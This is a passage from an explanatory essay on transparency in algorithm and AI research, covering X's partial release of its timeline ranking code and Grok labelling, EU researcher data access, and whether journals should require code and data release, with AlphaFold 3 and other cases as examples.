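Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where running code depends on something X did not publish. The models that estimate the chances are missing, as are the instructions for Grok, X's language model, which can label posts as spam, violent or low quality. The code shows that a filter can remove posts with some of these labels, but not what a post must contain to get one. X also published the training code and eight labels for a classifier of abusive posts, but not its weights or training data. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the released system that uses the classifier.

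Readers can also easily report abandoned rules as current ones if they don't check which parts of the code run. In 2023 the program multiplied the scores of paying "verified" authors by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Most traces of this rule are gone, and the rest are in code that no longer runs.

In January 2026 X published a rewritten system, which Bekavac and Mayer did not examine. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* reports that the company withheld the weights for different reactions "for security reasons" and said nothing about the training data. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, readers can see that a reply counts in a post's favour and a block against it, but not by how much.

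Bekavac and Mayer argue that an auditor of Grok would need more than its instructions and weights, because the model might label the same post differently on a second run. They also want a sample of the labels it actually gave, which amounts to a result matrix. Approved researchers may be able to get such material through the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets them request non-public data from very large platforms. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of that law, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

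### Should release be a condition of publication?

Supporters of a strict rule accept that companies may keep their work secret, but object when they also claim the authority of a peer-reviewed paper. Wankowicz and colleagues wrote that the amount of information published about AlphaFold 3 would have suited an announcement on a company website. Bryce Johnson, a doctoral student who wrote the Undark article, suggested that DeepMind could have posted the paper on a preprint server until the code was ready. The Institute of Medicine's 2012 report on omics tests had already recommended that journals require data and code.

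*Nature*'s main counter-argument is that companies would publish less, so everyone would know less about their work. This is plausible, but the AlphaFold 3 case is weak support for it, since DeepMind was able to release the model after all. DeepMind is only one company, though, and its strong scientific reputation to protect may make it atypical.

Privacy is a better reason for an exception, but researchers sometimes withhold more than it justifies. A hospital can't post its patients' scans, and research on rebuilding faces from vectors shows that processed data can identify people too. A file of scores and correct labels adds far less risk if the photographs are already public, as were the French ones Google used to test its eye-disease detector.

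Outsiders find it hard to assess safety reasons for withholding information. In its AlphaMissense paper, DeepMind wrote that it withheld part of the model to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications". Undark reports that the company's own AI team and an anonymous outside expert reviewed the decision. Their reasoning is unpublished, so readers can't judge it. X's argument is easier to follow, since people who know exactly how a spam filter works can get around it. But Bekavac and Mayer point out that outsiders can't tell which of X's omissions this argument justifies.

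These reasons all concern public release, and they are much weaker reasons to refuse access to a reviewer who has promised confidentiality, as happened to Dunbrack. NeurIPS already gives reviewers confidential access to submitted code. Even with such access, few reviewers could spend as long on a paper as Baggerly and Coombes spent on the Duke predictors, and other researchers would still have to trust the reviewers' conclusions.

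A strict rule would also exclude some honest work on data that belong to someone else, such as the American mammograms Google used. Strict rules achieve little without enforcement, as the ten failures at *Nature Genetics* show. Releasing data does not prevent mistakes, but the files that the cancer microbiome team published helped critics find them.

Editors could ask for a table with the prediction and correct label for each test item, as a compromise between full release and no release. TRIPOD+AI and the NeurIPS checklist don't require such a table. The 2025 guidelines for predictors of harmful mutations come closest, because they recommend that developers publish every score and the list of variants used in training.
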